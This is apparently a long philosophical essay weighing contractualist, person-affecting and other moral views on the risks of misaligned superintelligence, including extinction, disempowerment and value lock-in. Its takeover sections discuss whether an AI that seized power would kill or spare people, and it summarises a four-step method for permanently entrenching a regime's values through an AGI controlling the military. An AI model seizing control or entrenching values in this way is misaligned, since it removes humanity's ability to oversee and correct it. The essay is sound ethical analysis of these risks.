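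Judging the launch afterwards gives a different answer. If it fails, everyone alive has a complaint about dying early. If there is no launch, people who would have lived to 1,400 die at 80, and they lose far more years. A contractualist can reply that the people who end up worst off have the strongest complaints, or that killing someone is worse than failing to extend their life. If either is right, and a possible death counts as much as an actual one, the launch is forbidden.

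Counting every possible death in full would also forbid many other activities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a careful driver accidentally kills him. His complaint is stronger than anyone's about having to walk, so by this standard driving should have been banned. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice as a dilemma. If contractualists judge by outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks of most public policy, but if they judge by prospects, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

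Rüger's solution is to judge by the complaints people have afterwards, but discount each complaint by how likely it is that anyone will have it. Somebody will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, so the complaint there keeps almost all its strength. The launch has a 90% chance of killing nobody, so the complaint about early death counts at a tenth of its strength, and the launch may be permissible after all. Oddly, this makes a launch that was certain to kill a random tenth of humanity harder to justify than one with a 10% chance of killing everybody. Each means 800 million expected deaths, but only the second could end the human race.

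### People with more or less to lose

Rüger's main objection to Frick's view is that it makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the one ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which will leave those hostages slightly but permanently disfigured. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, Frick's view implies that you should let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. On a scale where full health is 10, death is 0 and disfigurement is 9.5, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Rüger thinks contractualists wanted to avoid exactly this trade of one life for many small benefits.

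The objection has less force against the launch, because nobody is already in the fatal box, and either everyone lives or everyone dies. But people differ in what they stand to gain. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern technology and is killed by debris from a passing plane. Air travel put him at risk without benefiting him. A contractualist can answer that Jeb does benefit from living in a society where people may pursue their own aims, even when this puts others at some small risk. The company can't give that answer, because a 10% risk is not small and a failed launch would end Jeb's way of life along with everyone else's.

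If Jeb has 40 years left and would refuse any treatment to extend his life, he loses four years in expectation from the launch, while his neighbour gains 1,220. If we compare only the size of their stakes, Jeb has the weaker objection. But people can also object to how they are treated. Suppose city officials have to remove hazardous waste, and can either warn everyone to stay indoors or do the work secretly. More people will be hurt if the officials give the warning, because some will come to look. Contractualists still favor the warning, because they think people have reason to want control over the risks they face and to reject a rule that lets officials hide the facts. A company that launches without asking, because it is sure that everyone will benefit, treats people much as the secretive officials do. This seems the best explanation of why the launch is wrong even if the odds are good.

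Other people have good reason to want the company to hurry. Rosa is 90 and expects to die this month. A launch today gives her a 90% chance of living another 1,400 years, while a launch next year would come too late to help her. Suppose a year of safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 9%. Waiting would then improve a healthy young person's odds by less than one percentage point. If the company should act on the strongest individual claim, it should launch today for Rosa's sake.

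Frick accepts something similar in a case about a trapped miner named Jones. We can rescue Jones, or spend the money on making the mine safer for a hundred others, which would save two of them on average. Frick would rescue Jones. When the other miners number a thousand and the expected deaths rise to twenty, he concedes that contractualism on its own "goes too far" and that we should also consider the total loss of life. Waiting a year saves about 79 million lives in expectation by making the launch safer, and loses about 56 million because people like Rosa die before it. That ratio is lower than the two to one at which Frick still rescues Jones, so his exception would not help here. A contractualist who thinks the company should wait needs a further principle, such as that Rosa's claim to be rescued is weaker than other people's claim not to be killed.

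### Would a vote settle it?

Nobody can opt out of a superintelligence the way they can avoid hazardous waste by staying indoors, so any consent would have to be collective. Polls suggest that the companies don't have it. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% favored fast, unregulated development. In a British poll that YouGov ran for ControlAI in January 2025, 60% favored a ban on AI smarter than humans. Both sponsors campaign for such a ban, and neither asked whether people would accept the risk in return for a thousand extra years of life. The results are good evidence that the public has not agreed to the risk, but weak evidence of how it would vote on Bostrom's gamble.

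Contractualists test a principle by whether people could reasonably reject it, so they would not treat a poll of what people actually say as decisive. A vote matters more to people who think a government can have the authority to impose risks that a company may not. Elected governments already approve airports and nuclear power stations over the objections of nearby residents.

But an American referendum would cover about 4% of the people at risk. Even a worldwide one would leave out children, who have the most years to lose. And a majority can accept a risk to its own members' lives more easily than it can waive Jeb's right. Requiring unanimity would give every person on Earth a veto, which would amount to a permanent ban. A more workable rule would require wide international agreement and cap the risk at a low level. A vote might legitimize a risk of one in ten thousand, but it is hard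 to see how it could legitimize a risk of one in ten.

Even unanimous consent might not be enough. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that if everyone alive agreed to let humanity end, they would still wrong earlier generations, who made sacrifices for posterity. The argument is attractive, but it seems too weak to count for much in a decision about AI. If the dead have a claim that humanity should continue, it is surely less urgent than the claim of eight billion living people to stay alive.

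### What is wrong with human extinction

The company's victims can object to being killed. Whether anybody can object to the loss of all later generations is more controversial. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. Millions of people who could have lived would never exist.
2. Civilisation and rational beings would disappear.
3. People alive at the time would suffer or die.
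4. They would also suffer psychological trauma.

She argued that a contractualist can accept only the last two. Someone who is never born has no point of view from which to reject a principle, and civilisation is not a person. If everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result, extinction would wrong no one. Frick also denies that causing extinction is wrong because it keeps possible people from being born. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that both philosophers assume too quickly that merely possible people cannot have claims on us. If they are right, contractualism could condemn extinction for some of the same reasons as the total view. Whoever is right, the victims' deaths are enough to condemn the company's launch.

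Finneron-Burns's conclusion is an equivalence view, on which extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths and suffering it involves. On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because of what would be missing afterwards, such as happy lives, art, science or the only beings known to act for moral reasons. The total view is one of these, but so are many views that don't add up welfare. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without people, usually because they believe that life contains too much suffering or that humans do too much damage to nature. The following table applies these views to different things a misaligned AI might do.

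| What the AI does | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades everyone, by honest argument, to have no children | Not bad if nobody suffers | Very bad | Good |
| Kills 99% of people, and the rest rebuild | Almost as bad as killing everyone | Often far less bad than killing everyone | Very bad, with no improvement afterwards |
| Kills everyone | Very bad because of the deaths and suffering | Worse still, because the future is lost too | Very bad while people are dying, though the empty world is an improvement |

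Most pro-extinctionists reject mass murder as a means of extinction. David Benatar, the best known of them, accepts only extinction that happens because people stop having children. So nearly everyone in this debate would condemn the company for risking everyone's lives. They would disagree about how much to spend on ensuring that a few people survive a disaster, because such survival matters enormously on many further-loss views but very little on equivalence views.

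An equivalence view can still treat extinction as worse than its death toll alone would make it. In most disasters, people can take comfort in thinking that their children or their country will survive. If they knew that everyone was about to die, they would lose that comfort, and their last weeks could be much worse. If an AI killed everyone without warning, people would avoid this distress but still lose their lives.

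### Claims that do not add up

Some philosophers who aren't contractualists also refuse to let many small benefits outweigh one person's life. On a non-aggregative view, we should always meet the strongest individual claim, however many weaker ones there are. On a partially aggregative view, numbers count only when the harms are similar in size, so ten people who face severe disability can outweigh one who faces death, but no number of people with headaches can.

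Heikkinen (2022) argues in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* that both views conflict with strong longtermism, the claim that in a wide range of decisions we should do whatever makes the far future go best. In Heikkinen's example, Lisa has $1 million to spend on medical treatment. She can either save one person from death now or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million minor ailments over several centuries. If benefits add up, she should choose the foundation, but on both views she should save the one person.

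In a second case, Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, and help about a thousand very poor households. Or she can give it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, for a tiny chance of greatly improving the lives of a vast number of future people. Before the outcome is known, each poor household has a strong claim because the help is certain, while each future person has a very weak one. Heikkinen concludes that Sarah should choose GiveDirectly.

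Greaves and MacAskill answer objections of this kind by arguing that ordinary moral limits give way when enough is at stake. Heikkinen replies that their principle seems plausible only because of the examples people use to support it. Most of us would tell a lie to save ten people from a murderer, but each of those ten has a stronger claim than the person we lie to. If we could prevent every broken fingernail in the history of the universe by letting one person die, the total at stake might be enormous, but nobody except that person would have much to lose. Heikkinen thinks human survival could have the same structure, since coming into existence may benefit a person less than escaping extreme poverty does.

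The argument is persuasive about Lisa but less so about Sarah. Heikkinen admits that no sensible view can put one certain benefit ahead of uncertain ones no matter how many there are, and so assumes that the AI donation is better in expected value, but not overwhelmingly better. Greaves and MacAskill would reject that assumption. On their figures, AI safety does thousands of times as much good as malaria nets even if humanity never leaves Earth.

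Sarah's choice also leaves out the people who are alive now. An AI that killed everyone would take eight billion lives, and no one has a stronger claim than the claim not to lose their life. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* concludes that contractualists should prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to work on existential risk, because any particular future person is so unlikely to exist, while we can be highly confident that the foundation will help poor people a great deal. But that confidence is about poor people as a group. On GiveWell's figures for its grant in the Congo, each net prevents about 0.0007 deaths, so before the nets are handed out, each child there has a claim to a small reduction in risk rather than to certain rescue. Everyone has the same kind of claim in the case of AI.

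But a net lowers the risk of each person who sleeps under it by more than alignment work would. If a billion dollars of alignment work saved as many years of life as the same money spent on nets, it would lower each living person's risk of death by about 6 in 100,000. A single net lowers the combined risk of the people who sleep under it by about 7 in 10,000. If only the strongest claim counts, a donor should buy nets even when alignment work does as much good in total.

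This disadvantage shrinks as the budget grows. Another billion dollars spent on nets protects different families, while another billion spent on alignment further protects the same eight billion people. If the later billions worked as well as the first, $12 billion of alignment work would give every person alive roughly as strong a claim as a net gives the person it protects. A government or a group of large funders could spend that much, but a private donor couldn't. The size of the budget matters less on a partially aggregative view that judges by complaints afterwards. Because there are deaths on both sides, the numbers count, and the donor again has to compare how many lives each option is likely to save.

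### Why the duty falls on developers first

Unlike the donor, the company creates the danger. By launching, it exposes each person to a 10% chance of death, about 140 times the reduction in risk that a net provides. A donor who buys nets instead of funding alignment research endangers nobody, and at worst fails to help. Most people who believe in rights think that failing to help is less serious than putting someone in danger, and that we have much more freedom in choosing whom to help.

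The objection to the launch is therefore mainly a reason for developers to make their systems safe before releasing them, or not release them. A company that wants to launch should pay for the alignment work needed to bring the risk below an acceptable limit, much as a chemical plant must pay for its own filters. Its engineers and investors share this duty because they help create the risk. Governments have a duty to enforce it because protecting citizens from one another is one of their basic tasks. People who have no part in building AI may have good reasons to donate to alignment research, but those reasons are of the same kind as the reasons to donate to any other charity that saves lives.

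## People live on but lose control

The case against the company's launch depends mostly on the risk of death. Suppose instead that AI systems kill nobody but make every important decision about the economy, the law and the use of force, and people can't take those decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls this permanent human disempowerment, which it defines as people losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation with no realistic way to regain it. People could still be numerous and rich, and their parliaments could still meet and pass laws, but those laws would have no effect.

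People could survive but lose control if an AI seized power and spared them, or if they gradually handed power over to AI.

### Would a takeover kill people?

Nate Soares thinks an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that an AI that cared nothing about people would have several reasons to get rid of them. It could use the energy stored in living things. If it enclosed the sun to collect power, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another that could become its rival. Horse numbers collapsed when cars arrived, and the remaining horses are here because some people like them. Soares thinks making an AI like us even slightly is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

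Paul Christiano replied in the comments that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, which would lose it between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they hardly care about. Even a very weak preference for human survival could therefore be enough for an AI to spare people. Christiano still put the chance that a takeover causes billions of deaths at around 50%, mainly because AI systems at war with one another might not be able to risk even a short delay.

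Ryan Greenblatt reached similar numbers in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guessed in 2025 that a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. He attributed 15 of those 25 percentage points to industry growing so fast that it ruins the environment. He thought the AI was about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, but he saw a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. An AI might also kill people to take power, and a weaker AI would have more need to.

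John Clark Levin expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He reasons that people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil, so an AI willing to kill billions would probably have to kill nearly everyone. He gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or nearly everyone, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. From this he calculates that a takeover would kill 89% of people on average. But that calculation is correct only if none of the cases in the 63% is a takeover, so it rules out bloodless takeovers by assumption. If a fifth of those cases were takeovers, the average would fall to about two-thirds.

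All these numbers are guesses, and both Greenblatt and Levin say that the disagreement should make little difference to what most people do. That is true on the total view, since the AI takes the galaxies whether or not it spares the Earth. Soares said he had given the question little thought for much the same reason. Another participant objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. The death toll also matters a great deal to a donor who counts only living people. If a takeover kills half of them, $1 billion of alignment work has to cut the chance of a takeover by about 12 in 100,000 to save as many years of life as the same money spent on malaria nets. That is twice the cut needed if a takeover kills everyone. The donor also has to decide how bad life would be for the survivors.

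### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI tries to seize it. Societies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A culture that left its members unable to work or raise children would not have lasted long. As AI takes over these roles, economies, states and cultures can do well without serving people.

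Losing control could feel like success at first. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which a company that relies on AI beats its rivals, so they copy it. Later, when a board overrules its AI's advice, the share price falls, and officials no longer understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. Media companies use AI to make more addictive content, which changes what people want and how they vote. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because economic power brings political influence and people persuaded that all is well don't object.

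Countries that depend on oil revenue are a precedent for the government's part in this. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that a state that earns its revenue from AI would have as little reason to look after its citizens as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia or Oman does. It also says that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Most citizens there live fairly comfortably but cannot vote out their rulers, so those two countries are a better guide than Venezuela to what comfortable disempowerment might look like.

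*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that everyone would lose power this way. If people own the AI systems, they receive the income, and governments can tax any income the systems keep. Even if most citizens lost their influence, the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to reach an agreement. The essay rates a future where all humans lose power even though alignment is solved as about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. This is persuasive about those few dozen people, but the other eight billion would have no more influence under a few owners than under the machines.

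Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for showing a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have usually provoked conflict. He is right that people would probably resist, but strikes lose their force once employers don't need workers, so resistance would have to come early.

### If people live worse

Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a faint concern for people might boil the oceans and keep everyone alive in a shelter. Suppose that life in the shelter is half as good as life now. People alive today together have about 260 billion years of life ahead of them, so they would lose the equivalent of 130 billion years, half of what they would lose in extinction. This is bad on every view that counts the welfare of living people.

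On the average view, the low welfare of generations born in the shelter counts in full. It also counts on wide person-affecting views, as long as people would have been born in the better future too. On narrow views, people born in the shelter have no complaint if their lives are worth living, because different people would have existed otherwise. If their lives are worse than nothing, creating them is objectionable even on the strictest person-affecting views, and extinction might be the better outcome.

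*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence is unlikely to mistreat people deliberately. Farm animals suffer because people get something out of them, whereas a superintelligence would have no use for people. This is a good reason not to expect exploitation, but it is less reassuring about neglect, since people have driven many species to extinction without wanting anything from them.

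### If people live long and comfortably

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humans will probably live good lives, but with only a tiny share of the universe's resources. The AIs it describes would feel about as much goodwill towards us as we might feel towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that we could preserve safely and with few resources.

According to hedonism, the better a life feels, the better it goes. A hedonist who counts only living people might find little wrong with this future, and might well prefer it to the present. If the AI's medicine gives people 1,400 more years instead of the 40 they have now, they are far better off. They would lose the rest of the universe, which the essay estimates to include about four billion reachable galaxies. That is about half a galaxy for each person now alive, and it is hard to see what use they would have for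 it. On the total view, the same future is almost as bad as extinction, though happy AIs might make up for some of the loss.

But even a hedonist has a reason to care about control, because people who cannot remove their rulers depend on those rulers staying kind. The table uses the same low death rate that gives a 1,400-year life, and adds a yearly chance that the AI stops protecting people and everyone dies.

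| Yearly chance that the AI stops protecting people | Life expectancy |
|---|---|
| None | 1,400 years |
| 0.1% | 583 years |
| 1% | 93 years |
| 2.5% | 39 years |

A 2.5% chance each year cancels the whole gain. But people in control also make mistakes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* compares people running a world full of superintelligent machines to a ten-year-old making big decisions, and suggests that refusing to hand control to an aligned AI could be a grave error. So for a hedonist, the choice depends on whether people or AI would be less likely to ruin things.

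### Running one's own life

Many philosophers think a good life involves more than pleasant experiences, and that directing one's own life is part of it. Greenblatt counts it as a kind of death if an AI rewires everyone's brain so that they adore the AI. A hedonist can't object to the rewiring if everyone feels wonderful afterwards, but most people would agree with Greenblatt.

Comfortable disempowerment need not involve anything like this. Grace is a nurse in Nairobi who chooses her friends, her religion and how to spend her evenings. She has one vote among millions and no influence over interest rates or what AI companies build. Under a benevolent AI, she would still make her own choices, and she would have better health and more free time. If autonomy means running her own life, she might gain autonomy. The objection applies only if the AI manipulates her or forbids things she wants to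 do.

Large enough gains in health could make up for a loss of autonomy. If losing control takes away a tenth of the value of each year, 1,400 years under the AI are worth as much as 1,260 free ones. Even if it takes away nine-tenths, they are worth 140, which is still more than 40. Rosa, the 90-year-old who expects to die this month, would be sensible to accept. Some people would not even see losing control as a loss. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that we want to be "the family pet" and have somebody look after us.

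But an aligned AI might offer the same health without the loss of control. Compared with that future, each person would lose a tenth of the value of 1,400 years, the equivalent of 140 years. Autonomy can therefore be a good reason to keep advanced AI under human control, even if it is a poor reason to reject the technology altogether.

### The pets of kind owners

The philosopher Philip Pettit has a stricter idea of freedom. He says one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning without having to answer to that person's interests or opinions. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he gives the Roman example of the slave, who remained unfree however much latitude the master allowed.

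Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a superintelligence that wishes us well. Such an AI would refrain from harming us only because it didn't want to, and that would make us its pets. Laws also interfere with people, but in a democracy citizens can challenge them and, in the last resort, overthrow the government. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow thinks we would need it to be unable to hurt us, and that even a guarantee that it will never want to isn't enough. He concludes that we have strong reason not to build one. His argument therefore counts against successful alignment almost as much as against misalignment.

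Luck replies that the same reasoning would make us hope that God does not exist. He also imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. In that case, he argues, an AI that could stop us would be better than one that couldn't. Luck thinks we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone intervening for the right reasons, though he isn't confident that an AI would be the right kind of agent to do so.

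The example shows that some harms are too great to accept for the sake of complete freedom from interference. But a ruler with only the power to prevent atrocities would be enough, so the example does not justify accepting one with unlimited power. Sparrow would answer that nobody could hold a superintelligence to such a limit. If he is right, we have to weigh domination against benefits such as centuries of good health, and Pettit's theory gives no way to do that.

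Many people already live with some domination. Sparrow mentions women and employees who have to anticipate the moods of someone more powerful, and *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that the algorithms behind advertising and social media influence people who have little power over them. Loss of control is therefore a matter of degree, but permanent disempowerment removes every remedy at once, including an employee's ability to resign and a legislature's ability to regulate social media.

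It is also unclear whether a machine can dominate anyone. Niko Kolodny, to whom Pettit is replying, thinks people's real complaint is about being placed beneath other people. If so, people may not have that complaint against an AI, just as they don't have it against the weather, though they could certainly complain of being beneath the AI's owners.

### Governing ourselves

A third reason to object is that people should decide together how their society works. If people lost the vote, they would together lose the power to change course, even though each person's vote had little influence. Billions of people already live under governments they can't vote out, and they would lose the prospect of ever having a say. Such governments do fall today, partly because they need soldiers who will obey and workers who will turn up. A ruler with AI soldiers and AI workers wouldn't need people to do either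 job.

This objection doesn't require the total view. If the AI keeps humanity going, later generations will exist whether or not people keep control, but if people lose it, each generation will be born without a say. People might choose to give up power in return for health, and they would still be governing themselves if they could take it back. Otherwise, one generation would have made the choice for all its descendants.

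### How much lost control can justify

Losing control is enough to make misalignment very bad, as the weak claim says, on any view that values self-government or freedom from domination. Hedonists can accept the weak claim in this case only if the AI might stop treating people well.

The middle claim depends on how much people would pay to avoid losing control. Cost-benefit analysis has no official figure for this, but suppose Americans would pay a tenth as much to avoid permanently losing control as to avoid death. With a life valued at $7 million and a 7% discount rate, $10 billion of alignment work would have to cut the chance of losing control by about 9 in 100,000 to be worth its cost. If that chance is 1% over a decade, the work has to remove less than a hundredth of that risk. That seems achievable when governments spend so little on alignment, so the middle claim is plausible here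 too, although the one-tenth figure is invented.

The strong claim fails unless freedom is worth far more than that. With ordinary lifespans and the same one-tenth loss, $1 billion would have to cut the chance that people lose control by 60 in 100,000 to do as much good as the same money spent on malaria nets. Anyone who thinks no amount of health makes up for a lack of political freedom should probably spend their money on the billions of people who lack it now.

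### Obedient AI in a few hands

Suppose alignment succeeds and every AI does what its owner wants. If a handful of people own the most powerful systems, they have power over everyone else. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues that this could be worse than rule by AI, because the kind of person who seizes power is often vengeful or cruel, while today's AI systems are mostly kind. It concedes that an AI might have alien values and produce nothing worthwhile. Someone who cares only about comfort could prefer either outcome, but anyone who objects to domination would still object to AI aligned to a few owners, because those owners would rule in the AI's place.

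Sharing power is not enough either, since laws can't restrain a superintelligence that ignores them. The risk of losing autonomy is therefore a reason both to work on technical alignment and to share power more widely. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as human oversight, progressive taxes on income from AI, and AI delegates that represent ordinary people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* favors leaving most of this work until later, when the problem is clearer and better AI can help. The paper on token taxes recommends passing the taxes before governments stop needing their citizens. Acting early seems safer, because people who have already lost their influence will have no means of demanding it back.

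But sharing power among more AI companies could backfire. In the most plausible scenario that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* can construct for everyone losing control, about twenty leading companies and several rival blocs face pressure to hand more decisions to their AI systems. Breaking up a dominant AI company might add to that pressure. Giving voters and courts real authority over a few companies would spread power without starting another race.

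## Values are fixed for people who will exist anyway

Whoever ends up in control, whether a few owners or an AI, may be able to permanently set the values that later generations live under. Greaves and MacAskill think this gives people who reject the total view a reason to care about the far future. If a misaligned AI took over, or a dictator used AI to rule the world, the future population would probably still be enormous, but its members might have much worse lives. Alignment work could therefore improve a vast number of lives, which matters even if creating happy people is not good in itself.

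This argument is separate from the one about extinction, though both rely on what Greaves and MacAskill call persistent states, meaning conditions the world will probably stay in for a very long time once it enters them. Extinction is one, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve twice. A world run by an AI with fixed goals could be another. Preventing extinction replaces an empty future with a populated one, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that its far-future benefits may outweigh the best near-term ones only on controversial views such as totalism. Preventing a bad takeover instead improves a future that would be populated either way. Someone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness, and so doesn't want to prolong it, can still want it to be less miserable.

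They expect a large population because a ruler with almost any ambition, such as building the grandest possible temples, would want more resources and more workers. Those workers might be mostly AIs, whose welfare would then have to count, but a dictator might also want a great many human followers. Suppose for now that the population is human.

### How values could become permanent

In the past, no set of values has had a secure hold on the world. Rulers die, they can't choose what their successors will believe, and the institutions they leave behind drift. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* admitted that his case for societies that stay stable for billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote such a report in 2022, *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence,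 is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The report defines global value lock-in as a change after which powerful actors could realistically end up with only a much smaller range of values than was possible before. Society can still change within that range.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, summarises how a dominant world power could do this:

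1. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce a particular constitution.
2. It gives that AGI authority over the army and police, which by then consist largely of AIs and robots, so that nobody can build a disloyal force.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. As the working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

The last step is like being able to summon James Madison and ask him what a clause of the American constitution meant.

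A ruler could also avoid dying. Forethought imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. A regime could design its citizens, both AI and human, to love it, so it would not need to spy on them. People might even fix their own beliefs. A zealot could have his brain altered so that no evidence would ever weaken his faith.

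Space could make the first division of power last, because whoever settles a region first might keep it. According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a group that holds a star system may be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker, because the distances are great and the defenders can threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants.

Temporary power can also become permanent, which MacAskill (2025) calls "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. A dictator who is secure for only ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and AGI might arrive during those twenty.

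*Beyond Existential Risk* considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Forethought expects the variance in how good the long-run future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Both estimates are personal judgements that aren't based on data. If the second is right, though, most of this century's effect on the far future has little to do with misalignment, and much of it depends on which people hold power.

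### Different values lead to different people

The main difficulty for this argument is the non-identity problem. Two futures with different values will soon contain entirely different people, so nobody born under the worse values would have been better off under the better ones.

Suppose Omar is alive today and three people will live later whatever happens. Who those three people are depends on which values prevail.

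| Person | Better values win | Worse values win |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 50 | 50 |
| Three later people | 80 each | – |
| Three different later people | – | 30 each |

The better values are ahead by 150 on both the total view and the wide view that Thomas sketches, which compares the three later lives in one future with the three in the other, regardless of who lives them. On a narrow view, there is no reason to prefer the better values, because only Omar exists in both futures and he has 50 either way. Greaves and MacAskill mention in a footnote that narrow views conflict with theirs, and they call such views implausible because they have this implication.

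If the later people under the worse values had −30 each, a narrow view that includes the asymmetry would still imply a duty to prevent those lives. Thornley's *Summary* of the argument describes alignment as a way to lower the chance of a large number of bad lives, and calls this important on all plausible moral views. This claim is safer than the original, which covers any improvement in how well later people live.

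Omar's own welfare matters too. If the worse values would bring him down to 40, a narrow view favours the better ones by 10 points. But suppose instead that securing the better values would lower his welfare by 5 points. On a narrow and hard view, we may not impose this loss on him, since nobody else counts. The better values are still ahead by 145 points on the wide view.

The result is more surprising when the worse regime has more subjects. Suppose it would create ten later people at 30 instead of three. Their total is 300, compared with 240 for three people at 80, so the total view favours the worse values. The wide view counts only three lives on each side and still favours the better values by 150, and the average view also favours them. A wide person-affecting view can therefore support preventing a large regime with mediocre lives when totalism does not.

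### How long lock-in has to last

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that a power ruling Earth could not rule forever, because it would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This makes little difference to a donor with a wide view. Suppose lock-in would halve the welfare of everyone who lives under it, ten billion people are born each century, and $1 billion of alignment work lowers the chance of lock-in by 1 in 100,000, which is Greaves and MacAskill's guess for AI catastrophes in general. The table shows how much good that work would do for later people, compared with spending the same money on malaria nets.

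| How long lock-in lasts | People who live under it | Good done, compared with nets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10 billion | About a fifth as much |
| 1,000 years | 100 billion | About twice as much |
| 10,000 years | 1 trillion | Over 20 times as much |
| 1 million years | 100 trillion | Over 2,000 times as much |

The two are equal if the regime lasts around 450 years, which falls within the "centuries" that *Here Are The Pathways* counts as lock-in. So on these inputs, a wide view supports even the strong claim. But a regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would last only a century on average, and the nets would do more good. The donor has to believe that AI can make a regime far more stable than that. The 1 in 100,000 is also a weak input, since it is no better supported here than it was for extinction.

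### Necessary people in the far future

Even a narrow view can give the far future great weight if enormous numbers of necessary people will live in it. People alive now are the obvious candidates. If medicine let eight billion of them live for a million years each, they would live eight quadrillion years in total. That equals the total for 10¹⁴ people living 80 years each, and 10¹⁴ is Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the number of future people if humanity stays on Earth. Omar would then have to live under the worse values for a million years, so he would have a very large complaint.

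An average lifespan of a million years requires a yearly death rate of about one in a million, roughly 700 times lower than a healthy 20-year-old's. It might be possible only for minds that run on computers and have backups. But even a 1% chance of it adds 10,000 years to each person's life expectancy, compared with the 32.5 years Lewis assumed.

If Omar's mind can be copied onto computers and every copy counts as Omar, just as Lefty and Righty might both count as Anna, then the number of necessary people has no obvious limit. If each copy is instead a new person, copying doesn't increase that number.

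The people who will exist anyway may also include aliens. Nothing we do today can affect a distant civilisation before light leaving Earth now reaches it, so everyone alive there at that moment will exist whatever we choose. The light could then change who is born next. But if those already alive live for a very long time, a civilisation descended from ours could later help or harm them. Its values would matter for their sake, even though its own members' existence would depend on our choices.

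The argument from long lives seems the strongest of these, because it doesn't depend on an unusual theory of identity or the existence of aliens. But like Bostrom's assumption of 1,400-year lives, it also strengthens the case for launching superintelligence quickly and raises the value of saving lives now with malaria nets.

### A better future that nobody has to choose

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen accepts that a future with happier people is better, even if they are different people, but he doubts that we have a duty to bring it about.

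In Mogensen's main example, Hiroko is planning to have a child. Because of an infection, a child she conceives now will be born blind, but one she conceives in a year will be able to see. Mogensen assumes, as most people do, that blindness makes a life go less well. Many people think Hiroko ought to wait. Yet she could permissibly have the blind child if her only alternative were to have no child, and she could permissibly have no child if her only alternative were to have a sighted one. Why, then, would it be wrong to have the blind child instead of the sighted one?

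These comparisons don't prove that she may go ahead, because being allowed to choose A over B and B over C doesn't always mean you may choose A over C. For example, you may risk your life to save a stranger instead of keeping a lunch date, and you may play video games instead of risking your life, but you may not play video games instead of keeping the date. Mogensen argues that anyone who thinks Hiroko must wait has to explain why her case is also an exception, and he finds no satisfactory explanation.

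Mogensen argues that Hiroko's case can be scaled up to match the much larger stakes in humanity's future. If she may decline to wait once, she may do so repeatedly, and with enough repetitions the lost welfare can be as large as we like. He also thinks the example is unusually favourable to a duty to wait, because we think of blindness as falling below what is normal. Few people believe that a mother must wait a year to have a child with superhuman senses, and most future people will probably be richer and healthier than we are anyway.

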